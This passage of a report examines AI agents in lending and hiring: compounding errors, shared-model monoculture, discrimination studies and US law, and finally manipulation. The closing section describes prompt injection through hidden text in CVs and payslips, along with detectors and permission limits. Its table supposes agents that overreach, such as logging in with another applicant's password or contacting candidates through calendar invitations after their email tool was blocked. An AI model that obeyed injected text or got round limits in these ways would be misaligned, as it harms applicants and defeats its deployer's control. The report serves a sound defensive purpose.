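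D can help detect a system that has stopped distinguishing between cases, but it cannot show whether the distinctions a system makes are right. A system that assigned verdicts at random would score close to 1, and a batch of equally good applicants should score 0 because they should all receive the same verdict.

D is unstable with samples this small. For one 40-agent chain in the second study, Han got a D of 0.21 from five repetitions and 0.41 from three. Adding agents also added text and model calls, so Han could not isolate the effect of chain length. Most of the runs used models with three or eight billion parameters, which are much weaker than the leading commercial models. Han also tested a leading commercial model on the invented cases at three chain lengths, and its differentiation still fell by 68% in the longest chain. Few lenders would use 50 agents on one loan, so the disagreement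 between one agent and ten is probably the more useful warning.

### How errors add up

A workflow can also fail because it has many steps, even if each one is reliable. Suppose a loan application passes through ten steps and each is right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

About 183 of the invented lender's 1,000 monthly applications would contain at least one mistake, though not every mistake would change the decision. Real systems can fall below the assumed 98%. *GraphFlow* (2026) describes a health care pilot in which 97.08% of attempts to create an order in the patient record system succeeded. At that rate, ten such calls in a row would all succeed about 74% of the time.

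The 82% figure assumes that the steps fail independently, so a mistake at step three doesn't change the chance of one at step seven. In practice, mistakes may cluster in difficult files, such as those of people with several jobs. If all ten steps failed on the same 2% of files, 98% of applications would have no mistakes. If every mistake fell on a different file, 80% would have none. The 82% figure is therefore close to the worst case, as long as each step is right 98% of the time inside the workflow. Clustering increases the share of applications without mistakes, but it concentrates the mistakes on fewer applicants.

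The result can fall below 80% if the lender measured the 98% by testing each step alone on correct inputs, because in the workflow a step may receive an earlier step's mistake. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how later steps reuse a wrong intermediate result as if it were correct, so the final output is self-consistent but wrong. This happened to the applicant with two jobs. Han found a related problem with repeatability, as opposed to correctness: a single call to one model reproduced its output exactly in about 97% of cases. At that rate, a chain of 11 calls should reproduce its output about 70% of the time, but Han observed 45%.

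One mistake may make the next more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one coding agent's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Hard tasks could explain part of that gap, because they cause both the first failure and the second.

Tests of whole tasks disagree about whether the formula predicts too much success or too little. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models office-style tasks that required a series of calls to other software. The models completed 93% of single subtasks and 74% of chains of 20, leaving out chains that no model completed. Success on the long chains was 33 percentage points higher than independent errors would predict. Part of this gap arose because the grading did not check every subtask in a chain, and efficient runs could skip some. *Beyond pass@1* (2026)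 found that reliability fell faster than independent errors would predict as tasks got longer. The paper attributes this to correlated errors, but correlation alone would leave more runs free of mistakes. More likely, the individual steps became less reliable in longer tasks. A lender therefore can't rely on the formula for its own workflow and has to run complete cases and count how many succeed.

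Wan and colleagues also found that in 77% of the failed runs on these chains, the agent had done the work correctly and failed only when it delivered the final answer. An assessment of the agent's actions alone would have missed most of the failures.

Checks between steps can raise reliability, but a bad check lowers it. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for a step's reliability p′ once a check follows it:

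p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

Here p is a step's reliability without the check, c is the share of errors that the check flags, and r is the share of flagged errors that it repairs. The check also wrongly flags a share f of correct steps and introduces errors into a share b of those. For example, a check might flag 70% of errors and repair 80% of those, but also flag 5% of correct steps and introduce errors into 10% of those. A step's reliability would then rise from 98% to 98.6%, and that of the ten-step workflow from 82% to 87%. If the check wrongly flagged 20% of correct steps instead, the workflow's reliability would fall to 75%, because most steps are already correct and the check has many more chances to spoil one of them than to repair an error.

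The formula, too, assumes that errors are independent, but a checker built on the same model as the agent it checks may misread the same payslip in the same way. It also ignores what the checker can see. A human or agent reviewer that sees only the summary cannot catch what the summary omits.

### When many firms rely on the same system

The applicant's situation is worse if the next lender uses the same system. Han measured how concentrated the use of automated underwriting systems is in US mortgage lending, using 24.4 million applications to 4,487 lenders in six large states from 2019 to 2023. Each year, two systems, one owned by Fannie Mae and the other by Freddie Mac, evaluated between 78% and 90% of the applications that went through automated underwriting. More than a third of the lenders that used automated underwriting sent over 99% of these decisions through a single system. The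 data show that many lenders use the same systems, but don't establish that the same people were refused everywhere. These systems are also older underwriting software, not AI agents.

Agents could create the same dependence at the level of the language model, because firms that buy different products may still use the same model. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), two Federal Reserve economists show mathematically that a shared model gives a group of agents a minimum level of risk that adding more agents does not reduce. Their numbers are illustrative, so they do not measure how large this risk is today.

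The best field evidence on correlated refusals comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position then recommended or rejected them. On average, the models rejected 42% of applications.

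Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If the decisions were independent, the average rejection rate would imply about 3%. Of those who applied to ten, 4% got none, compared with roughly 0.02% expected by the same calculation. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so this 4% is about 20 people, but rejection by every employer was more common than chance would predict at each number of applications the researchers examined. One reason is that pymetrics kept people's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against an applicant with several employers.

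Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies and the refusals were consistent with the companies deciding independently. The contrast is weaker than it looks because the earlier researchers made their CVs about equally attractive. Real applicants differ, and a weak applicant will be refused by many recruiters even if they decide independently. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the applicants' quality, so their data show that refusals cluster, but not how many of the people refused everywhere would have been good at the job.

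Buying from different providers may not solve the problem. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had language models from ten providers choose between pairs of synthetic candidates for the same vacancy. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. The share of candidates excluded rose from 5.6% with the raw models, which only predict text, to 17.3% with the finished versions, which had been trained to act as assistants. Most of the increase came from greater agreement about qualifications, although the finished models also shared a bias against older applicants. The models were mid-sized and saw only short profiles, but the result suggests that some correlation between models' decisions is a side effect of better judgement, which makes it harder to call every repeated refusal a fault.

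*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) goes further, arguing that the danger of a shared system is overstated. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. With a shared algorithm, a candidate ranked second by one employer may be ranked first by the next, because the first employer has already hired the top candidate. The paper also argues that discrimination is easier to find and correct when all outcomes follow from a single ranking.

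The argument about numbers works less well for loans. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm excludes more people if every firm takes anyone above a fixed score, though they consider this unrealistic for jobs. Lending is closer to that case, since a lender with enough funds can approve everyone who qualifies. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of the people who would repay. If their mistakes are independent, all five refuse only 0.03% of these people, but if they share a model, all five refuse the same 20%.

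Independent mistakes also cause harm. If each lender also wrongly accepts 20% of the people who would not repay, about 67% of these people can get a loan from at least one lender, compared with 20% when the lenders share a model. Some of them would be better off without the loan. A shared model makes both approvals and rejections more consistent across lenders, so the case for it depends on how good the model is.

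The pymetrics study supports the claim about auditing. Because one vendor held all the models, it could run 939 applicants through 495 of them for the researchers, who found that even the least successful applicant would have received 52 recommendations. Nobody could repeat that test with the separate recruiters of 156 employers. But the researchers needed the vendor's agreement, and no employer could have found this result alone, since each sees only its own refusals. Likewise, the invented lender can test its own workflow from end to end without learning that other lenders use the same model and have refused the same woman. But it can record which provider's model each of its agents uses, so that a regulator with similar records from other lenders can look for overlap.

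## Discrimination in lending and hiring by agents

The hypothetical lender's workflow rejects applicants who need a second income to qualify. If more women than men need one, the workflow harms women as a group, even though none of the three agents considers an applicant's sex. The law distinguishes this from deliberate unequal treatment, and the two need different tests.

### Treatment, impact and proxies

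Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or age. The lender would be doing this if its retrieval agent asked for extra proof of income whenever an applicant had a woman's first name.

Disparate impact means that a neutral practice falls more heavily on a protected group without a good enough justification. The missing second job could be an example, because the lender summarises every file the same way but women lose more loans, and the lender has no business reason to ignore real income.

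A proxy is a fact that correlates with a protected characteristic, as neighbourhood often does with race. A lender that avoids a neighbourhood to avoid its Black residents practises disparate treatment. If its model instead learned from old loans to mark the neighbourhood down, the result may be disparate impact. Deleting race and sex from the file does not prevent either kind of discrimination. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) describes a hiring tool, since abandoned by Amazon, that learned from past hiring in male-dominated jobs and marked down CVs containing the word "women". In the paper's tests, recent models were fairer on sex and race than earlier ones but were still biased on educational background, which can also be a proxy.

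### The selection-rate ratio

The usual first check for disparate impact compares selection rates. If an employer selects 40% of one group and 30% of another, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. In 1978, US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) as a sign of possible disparate impact in hiring. The rule is not a legal limit. Credit law has no equivalent, though lenders can calculate the same ratio.

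In a workflow, the ratios multiply. The table follows two equally qualified groups through a recruiting agent's three stages.

| Stage | First group | Second group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search finds the person | 50% | 45% | 0.90 |
| The screening passes the person | 60% | 54% | 0.90 |
| The interview leads to an offer | 40% | 36% | 0.90 |
| All three stages | 12.0% | 8.7% | 0.73 |

An employer that audits the three stages separately would find that each one passes, even though, of 1,000 people in each group, 120 from the first get an offer and only 87 from the second do. Checking only the final totals can also miss discrimination. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that balanced totals do not excuse a discriminatory test at an earlier stage, so an employer needs to check both the individual stages and the totals.

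The ratio of two groups' selection rates is a crude measure. When groups are small, a single decision can change it substantially. If four of ten applicants are selected from one group and three of ten from the other, the ratio is 0.75, and selecting one more from the second group would raise it to 1. The ratio also depends on how high the rates are. A difference of two percentage points gives a ratio of 0.96 if the rates are 50% and 48%, but 0.67 if they are 6% and 4%.

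A passing ratio can also hide harm. Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply to the invented lender each month, and its policy, correctly applied, would approve 400 of each. Because second incomes are missing, the lender wrongly refuses 70 of those women and 30 of those men. The approval rates are then 66% and 74%, a ratio of 0.89, so the lender passes the check.

### Where an agent adds bias of its own

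Unlike a scorecard, which only weighs the facts on an application form, an agent also chooses which facts to look for, and that choice can be discriminatory. A recruiting agent that searches for "recent graduates" will find few people over 40, however its model rates older workers. A loan agent might request more documents from some applicants than from others, and each request delays the loan and gives the applicant another chance to drop out.

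An agent can also discriminate in choosing whom to contact. Employers usually calculate selection rates from the people who applied, so the rates leave out people the agent never approached. To include them, employers have to keep a record of everyone the search returned.

The better experiments on such steps concern summaries. In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024), one model summarised CVs and a second scored the summaries; a score of 9 or 10 out of 10 earned an interview. The gap in interview rates between the best- and worst-off of four groups was 5.2 percentage points when the summarising model saw the applicants' names, and 2 points when only the scoring model saw them. An audit of the scoring model alone would have missed most of this gap. The models are now old, but the invented lender's risk agent and decider agent divide their work in the same way.

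In *Bias in the Tails* (2026), Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues had four models write nearly a million CV summaries in which only the applicant's name changed. The factual sentences stayed largely the same, but the sentence judging the applicant's fit for the job varied slightly with the name, mostly in rare, extreme cases. When a model then made hiring decisions from these summaries, changing the name flipped some decisions, but no group consistently lost. A selection-rate ratio can't detect these flips because gains and losses cancel out within each group, even though individual candidates still lose interviews because of their names. An earlier test, *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), found that summaries changed much more with cues about race than with cues about sex.

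An agent's memory can carry a bias from one case to the next. *Procedure Inference as Memory* (2026) describes a hiring assistant that stores a recruiter's past activity and infers written procedures from it. Suppose the recruiter rejects five candidates who happen to have taken career breaks, but rejects each for a reason unrelated to the break. Such an assistant might infer that she prefers unbroken careers and give a lower rank to the next mother returning to work. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026) includes a possible control in which a second agent checks each retrieved memory for stereotypes and attaches a warning before the main agent uses it.

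Bias can also arise when models discuss a decision. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) had three different models debate whether a bank customer would default or whether a person earned over $50,000. For up to five rounds, the models saw one another's answers and tried to agree. The researchers measured bias as the difference in accuracy between predictions about men and about women.

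In one trio, the models had gaps of 10.8 to 11.5 percentage points on their own, but 13.3 or 13.6 when they debated, depending on the debate format. In another trio, debate reduced the gap. Across all the trios, the gap typically shrank slightly, but in the worst 1% of comparisons it more than doubled. The researchers could not predict a group's bias from its members. Both datasets are standard benchmarks from the 1990s, and a gap in accuracy is not the same as a gap in approvals.

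### What paired CVs reveal about current models

A paired-CV test presents the same qualifications twice and changes only a cue to identity, usually the name. Economists developed the method to test human employers. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied it to 14 language models. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real entry-level jobs, answering "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should be offered a phone interview.

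The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured candidates with distinctively White names by 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black candidates, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no detectable gap. GPT-3.5-turbo was also the only model to favour men, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. The newest OpenAI model in the test, GPT-5.4-mini, had no detectable gap on race or sex. The evidence for this reversal includes only one early model.

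Those were bare applications. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added details a real employer would supply, such as the company's name, location and culture description from its careers page. All the prompts told the models not to discriminate. These instructions worked in the simple setting, where the four open models they tested had gaps under 2 points. Adding a description of Meta raised one model's gap from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black candidates. Across all models and settings, gaps reached 12 points, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

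The details interacted in ways that were hard to predict. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". Asking for reasons first removed the gaps, but telling the models to accept only the top 10% brought them back. That last test used an older Claude model because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. Deleting the diversity language from Meta's description made little difference. The models also responded to a proxy for race, favouring members of alumni networks from historically Black universities over those from mostly White ones even when no names were given. An employer therefore can't rely on its provider's fairness test, since the employer's own careers page may change the result.

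Most of these studies don't check whether the model picks good candidates. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They took a CV that met a job's requirements and made a second version by adding preferred qualifications or removing required ones, so that one candidate was plainly better. When the two CVs differed by a single qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better one in about 90% of pairs, GPT-5 in about 87% and Llama 3.3 70B in under half. In most errors, the model chose neither candidate, which is safer than choosing the worse one if a person then looks at both CVs.

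The researchers also tested equally qualified pairs, where the right answer was a tie. When awards or memberships revealed race and sex, models wrongly preferred White men in 14% of cases and members of the other groups in 24% on average. When ties weren't allowed, GPT-5 chose almost evenly between the groups, but Claude Sonnet 4, the most accurate model, did not, so accuracy and fairness need separate tests. Accuracy also matters legally. An employer accused of disparate impact has to show that its method relates to the job, and would struggle to do so with a model that often can't identify the better candidate. On real CVs, the models' accuracy fell by a further nine percentage points on average.

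By contrast, all five models tested in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gave men higher average salary estimates than women, by 1% to 3%. The researchers completed 2,484 anonymous CVs in 12 versions each, using different adjectives for men and women, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When both sexes had the same wording, the name, title and pronouns alone still raised men's estimates in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

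Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, show how easily chance can look like bias. A model may score the same CV differently each time. If researchers take the highest score minus the lowest across six groups, and compare it with the difference between two repeated scores, the first number will be larger even when names have no effect, because six random draws spread more widely than two. For normally distributed noise,

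E[R₆] / E[R₂] = 2.53 / 1.13 ≈ 2.25

where Rₖ is the range of k draws. The team's first draft had reported a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial bias, and almost all of it was this artefact.

After the correction, four of 34 tests still showed a consistent order among the groups. All four were in hiring, and White men came last, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. In one, the selection rates were 50.0% for White men and 64.6% for Black women. The ratio of 0.77 is below the four-fifths threshold, but it comes from only 24 invented profiles.

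### Models that prefer their own writing

Many applicants now write their CVs with the same models that employers use to read them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 CVs written by people and had several models rewrite only the opening summary. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one. If p is the probability that it chooses its own when both are equally good, the bias is

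b = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

The major models had a bias of 67% to 82% toward their own text over human-written text, meaning they chose their own in roughly 84% to 91% of comparisons. In simulated shortlists for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their summaries with the evaluator's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own. Preferences between one AI's text and another's were less consistent.

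The effect would probably be smaller in real screening, because the models received only the summaries, not the work history. Telling the model to ignore who wrote the text, or having several models vote, reduced the bias by 17% to 63%. Writing without AI is not a protected characteristic, so this preference isn't unlawful discrimination in itself. It could have a disparate impact if, for example, older applicants use AI writing tools less.

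### Loan applications

In an early experiment in 2024, researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo 6,000 mortgage applications, based on 1,000 real ones, that stated each applicant's race. They found racial disparities, but a lender wouldn't normally tell its model an applicant's race. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested neighbourhood as a proxy for race instead. The researchers took 8,373 real applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents and made a second version of each, keeping the applicant's finances the same but changing the neighbourhood to a mostly White one with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area.

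Three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of the original, Hispanic-neighbourhood versions and 34.0% of the White-neighbourhood versions. Its approval rates were therefore 45.3% and 66.0%, a ratio of 0.69. The fourth model, from Mistral, showed almost no gap in its decisions. But when it refused both versions, it usually listed more reasons for the minority-neighbourhood one, which gives the applicant more to fix before reapplying. Instructions to ignore the neighbourhood did not reliably reduce the gap and sometimes widened it.

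The study's design probably enlarges these gaps, because the models were small and the prompt stated the neighbourhood's minority share as a percentage, which is a much more explicit cue than an address. Real lenders had also refused all the applications, so the rates do not describe ordinary borrowers. Leaving the percentage out of the prompt works for a single call, but an agent with a search tool could look up the applicant's address and find the same information.

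### Why the results conflict

| Study | Identity cue | Output | Main result | What ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Name | Phone interview | Later models even, or up to 3 points for Black candidates | Single calls |
| Karvonen and Marks | Name or university | Interview | Up to 12 points for Black and female candidates | Single calls |
| Castleman and colleagues | Name, award or membership | Choice between two CVs | Often against White men; GPT-5 nearly even | Single calls |
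| Keita and colleagues | Name, pronouns, memberships, adjectives | Salary | 1–3% more for men | Single calls |
| Morla and colleagues | Name | Hiring and loan decisions | Small, against White men in hiring; none found in lending | Single calls |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Neighbourhood's minority share | Mortgage approval | Up to 20.6 points against Hispanic neighbourhoods | Single calls |
| Madigan and colleagues | Stated sex | Credit risk and income | Gap grew or shrank unpredictably | Three models in debate, without tools |

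Some of the disagreement comes from the age of the models. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first trained models away from the prejudices in their source text, overcorrected, and later came closer to neutral. This explanation fits OpenAI's models, but nobody outside the companies can check the training. It also doesn't explain the mortgage results. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black candidates more than any other model in the phone-interview test, yet it had the largest gaps against minority neighbourhoods in the mortgage results. A model may have learned to be careful with names and still treat a neighbourhood statistic as ordinary financial information.

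Bias also varies with the kind of output requested. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women by about two points for interviews, while a DeepSeek model in the salary test gave men the higher estimates. An employer that uses one model for both tasks could favour women when shortlisting and men when proposing pay. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that the wording of the job advertisement can also change which gender a model favours. Results also carry over poorly between fields. In *HALF* (2025), by Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, GPT-4.1 scored 0.68 out of 1 for fairness in recruitment but only 0.10 on a mental health task.

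None of these experiments tested an agent that chose its own steps, used tools and acted on the results. AgentFairBench used a single model call in each condition. In one condition the model could request more information, and it did so at similar rates for every group, but it never received any. Zhao and Wei's review of recruitment AI found no work that evaluated usefulness, fairness, privacy and security together. Bias in what agents search for and whom they contact is therefore largely unmeasured, and it is safest for a deployer not to assume the size or direction of the bias in its own workflow.

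### The law in late 2026

Disparate treatment remains illegal in US lending and employment. The federal government has retreated from disparate impact in both areas, but further in lending than in employment.

In employment, the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. An executive order in April 2025 directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. In September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination laws, moved to close its pending complaints of this kind. Neither step changed the statute, so rejected applicants can still sue, but they have to find the evidence and pay the lawyers themselves.

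The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no similar wording. Disparate-impact claims in ordinary lending rested largely on a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau regulation. In November 2025 the Bureau proposed removing it, arguing that the Act does not allow such claims, and the final rule, issued in April 2026, took effect in July. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so a judge could still disagree with the Bureau. Mortgages have separate protection because in 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act.

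States can fill part of the gap. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations that included disparate impact from its AI underwriting. One disputed input was the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, a proxy that the applicant cannot change. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. The hypothetical lender, which makes personal loans, would therefore face more legal risk from some states than from the federal government.

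The main US case on hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and every employer turned him down. Workday replied that the employers made the decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' "agent", in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf, because the employers had given it part of the job of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 she let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. According to Gao and colleagues, a June 2026 ruling held that Workday must face class-action claims over race, sex and age.

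These rulings decide who can be sued and for what, but do not establish that the software discriminated. Even so, a provider can no longer count on its customers to bear all the liability. The theory fits AI agents well because an agent that screens and rejects candidates does more of the employer's work than software that only ranks them. The employer is still responsible for its own hiring.

Any of these claims requires data on who belongs to which group, and privacy law restricts that data. The GDPR gives special protection to data on ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation, though not to sex or age. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use such data to look for bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments now in force extend this permission to a wider range of AI systems and models. The use must be strictly necessary, and a firm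 must first consider whether less sensitive or synthetic data would do. It must also restrict access to the data and delete it in good time. The amendments don't require firms to test for bias.

US federal rules require lenders to collect applicants' race and sex for most mortgages but generally forbid them to ask about either for other loans. A personal-loan lender that wants to test for racial proxies therefore usually has to guess its applicants' race from their surnames and addresses, which are also proxies.

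### Should firms have to look for a fairer method?

A disparate-impact case in employment has three steps. The applicant shows that a practice harms her group more than others, the employer shows that the practice is job-related and necessary, and the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally good method with less impact, known as a less discriminatory alternative. The third step gives employers a reason to look for such an alternative but does not require them to search in advance. As late as January 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported that its examiners had told some lenders to search for alternatives to their credit models. The Bureau's new rule removes the legal basis for that demand.

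The best argument for giving lenders and employers a duty to search for fairer methods is that nobody else can do it. A rejected applicant has no access to the model, the prompts or the other applicants' files. Fairer methods may also cost little. The hypothetical lender could avoid all 100 wrongful refusals, 70 of which affect women, just by making its summary list every payslip, and its loans would be no riskier under its own policy.

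Karvonen and Marks found a more technical example. They compared a model's internal activations on texts about different groups, which gave them a direction, u, that corresponds to race or sex. They then moved every activation, v, to the midpoint, b, along that direction:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

This reduced the gaps to under 2.5 points in every setting, including those where instructions had failed. Two of the four models lost less than half a point on a general knowledge test, while the worst-affected model lost 3.7 points. The method requires access to the model's internals, so when an employer rents a closed model, only the provider can use it. A duty that fell only on deployers would not cover this alternative.

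Opponents object that the search has no natural end, because a workflow has countless combinations of models, prompts and cut-offs. A firm that tries 200 of them on one sample will find some that look fair by luck. The correction by Morla and colleagues shows this worry is justified. The search also carries a legal risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a city had discriminated when it threw out a promotion exam because too few Black candidates had done well. Choosing a fairer method before anyone applies is different from cancelling results afterwards, but a firm that selects its model by racial outcomes may have to argue that in court. The tests in which models favoured Black and female candidates suggest that attempts to remove one bias can create another.

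These objections are stronger against an unlimited search than a modest one. A firm could compare the few designs it was already seriously considering, decide beforehand how much accuracy it would give up, and check the chosen design on new cases. It could start with errors such as missing incomes and misread documents, because correcting them doesn't require trading off one group against another or making choices based on race.

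## Manipulated agents and agents that exceed their authority

The invented lender's agents refused a creditworthy woman while doing only what the lender set them up to do. Other failures begin when an agent does something its deployer never intended, or is able to because nobody restricted it. The table lists three such problems, which need different controls even though one incident can involve all of them.

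| Problem | In lending | In hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation: an outsider steers the agent | Hidden text in a business plan leads the agent to skip the check on existing debts | A passage on a candidate's portfolio site leads the agent to rank her first |
| Excess permission: the agent can do more than its task requires | The agent that collects payslips can also change interest rates | The agent that schedules interviews can open every employee's HR file |
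| Overreach: the agent pursues its task past a limit that nobody lifted | A payroll site refuses the agent access, so it logs in with a password from another applicant's file | A recruiter blocks the agent's email tool until she approves the shortlist, so it contacts candidates through calendar invitations |

### Instructions inside applicants' documents

A credit scorecard reads the income field only as a number, but a language model receives the employer's instructions and the candidate's CV as one sequence of text. Markers can show where the CV begins and ends, but the model has only learned from examples to treat the two parts differently, and it sometimes fails to. It may then follow a sentence in the CV as if the employer had written it. Security researchers call an attack that exploits this "prompt injection".

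Handoffs between agents can hide the attack. If the lender's risk agent follows an instruction in a payslip file and writes a higher income into its summary, the decider agent receives an ordinary-looking figure with no trace of the instruction.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real CVs from the recruiting software company hireEZ. About 1% contained hidden text meant to influence screening. In over 90% of these cases, the text added material such as a list of skills or invented experience, rather than giving instructions. Such additions can fool a simple keyword search as well as a language model. The study measured how common the attempts were, but not how many changed a decision.

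Experiments suggest that attackers could manipulate many CV-screening agents by adding text to a CV. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) tested nine models, and some types of attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. In one set of results, average success ranged from 29.4% to 37.8%, depending on where in the CV the attacker put the text. Defensive instructions in the prompt reduced this to between 21.5% and 26.4%, about 70% of the earlier rates. Several of the models were small, and the newest commercial ones may resist these attacks better.

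The definition of a successful attack also matters, because a model may repeat a hidden passage without changing its verdict. *ResumeShield* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the screening outcome changed. Its benchmark covers nine ways of concealing text and includes an attacker who adapts to the defence. The paper's own defence is channel separation, which generally means keeping the employer's instructions apart from the applicant's text.

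Another approach is to look for the hidden text itself. Zhang and colleagues built two detectors, which hireEZ has deployed. One finds text that is tiny or nearly the same colour as its background, then has a language model judge whether someone hid it on purpose. The other compares an image of the page with the text that software extracts from the file, and flags words that appear only in the extracted text. General-purpose detectors did worse, partly because a short hidden passage is hard to find in a long CV.

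A detector can also harm honest candidates, because formatting accidents leave invisible text in some CVs. Suppose an employer receives 5,000 CVs, 50 of them manipulated, and its detector catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the honest ones. It will flag 45 manipulated CVs and about 50 honest ones, so if the employer rejected every flagged CV, just over half of those candidates would have done nothing wrong.

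It would be fairer to discard whatever a human reader could not see, then assess the rest. Visible text can carry instructions too, so the lender should also restrict what its document-reading agent can pass on. An agent that can return only an amount, an employer and a date cannot forward a command. It could still forward a false amount, but the lender can catch that by comparing the payslips with the deposits on the bank statement.

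### When the applicant has an agent too

Suppose the applicant with two jobs has her own AI agent, which reads the lender's policy and adds a visible note to her application. In the note, the agent gives her income as $3,300 a month and asks the lender to count the payslips from both employers. This is advocacy, much like a letter from a mortgage broker. The note is true, staff could check it in a minute, and it would correct the lender's mistake, but a detector that removes anything resembling an instruction might delete it.

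Most cases can be settled by asking whether the information is true and whether a human reviewer can see it. Inventing an employer is fraud, whether a person or an agent does it. Hiding a list of skills in a CV is manipulation even if the candidate has all of them, because a human reviewer cannot see the list to question it. Candidates can fairly object to crude filters, such as the one in Gao and Jiang's screening experiment, which rejected CVs that named too few of the required skills. But candidates can list their real skills openly, so these filters don't force them to hide text.

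Some tactics pass both tests and still seem wrong. An applicant's agent might submit 40 truthful versions of the same CV, each worded differently, until one gets through. The later versions add no evidence about her and succeed only because the employer's model is inconsistent. The employer can prevent this by accepting only one application per person for each vacancy.

Xu and colleagues found that a candidate may also gain an advantage by writing her CV with the same model that the employer uses to read it. Calling that manipulation would be harsh, since she may not know which model the employer uses. The employer is responsible for fixing screening flaws that create an unfair advantage, and the applicant is responsible for concealment and false statements.

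Even that division is hard to apply if the applicant never saw what her agent wrote. The agent may have added a hidden passage or rounded up her income because she asked it to do everything it could to get the loan. A lender that immediately refuses her punishes her for her agent's overreach. The lender could instead set the altered file aside and ask her to confirm the facts, then treat a false confirmation as her own act.

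### Permissions the task does not need

Excess permission does no harm by itself, but it increases the damage that a manipulated or mistaken agent can do. The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving each agent only the permissions its task requires, and only for as long as it requires them. For the invented lender, the permissions might look like this:

| Who | Read the credit file | Change the price | Send a letter |
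|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval agent | Open case only | No | Requests for missing documents, from a template |
| Risk agent | Open case only | No | No |
| Decider agent | Open case only | Only within the lender's rate table | Approvals and refusals, once the income check has passed |
| Member of staff | Cases assigned to her | Outside the rate table, with a recorded reason | Yes |

The decider agent gains a permission here, because it saw only the summary in the original workflow. An agent that decides on income needs to be able to open the payslips, though people applying least privilege can easily fall into a habit of removing access. Reading one applicant's file carries much less risk than reading everyone's or sending letters.

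These limits work only if other software can distinguish the agents. Each agent needs its own identity, with its own login credentials, as an employee would have. If all three share one account, the letter system cannot distinguish the risk agent from the decider agent and has to accept requests from both. Staff who investigate a wrongful refusal will also not know which agent sent it.

Separate identities solve only part of the problem, because agents can act through one another. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists among the threats agents that impersonate more privileged agents or inherit their privileges by interacting with them. For example, the retrieval agent cannot send a refusal, but it might ask the decider agent to send one. The letter system should therefore check both which agent is asking and whether the case is ready for a decision.

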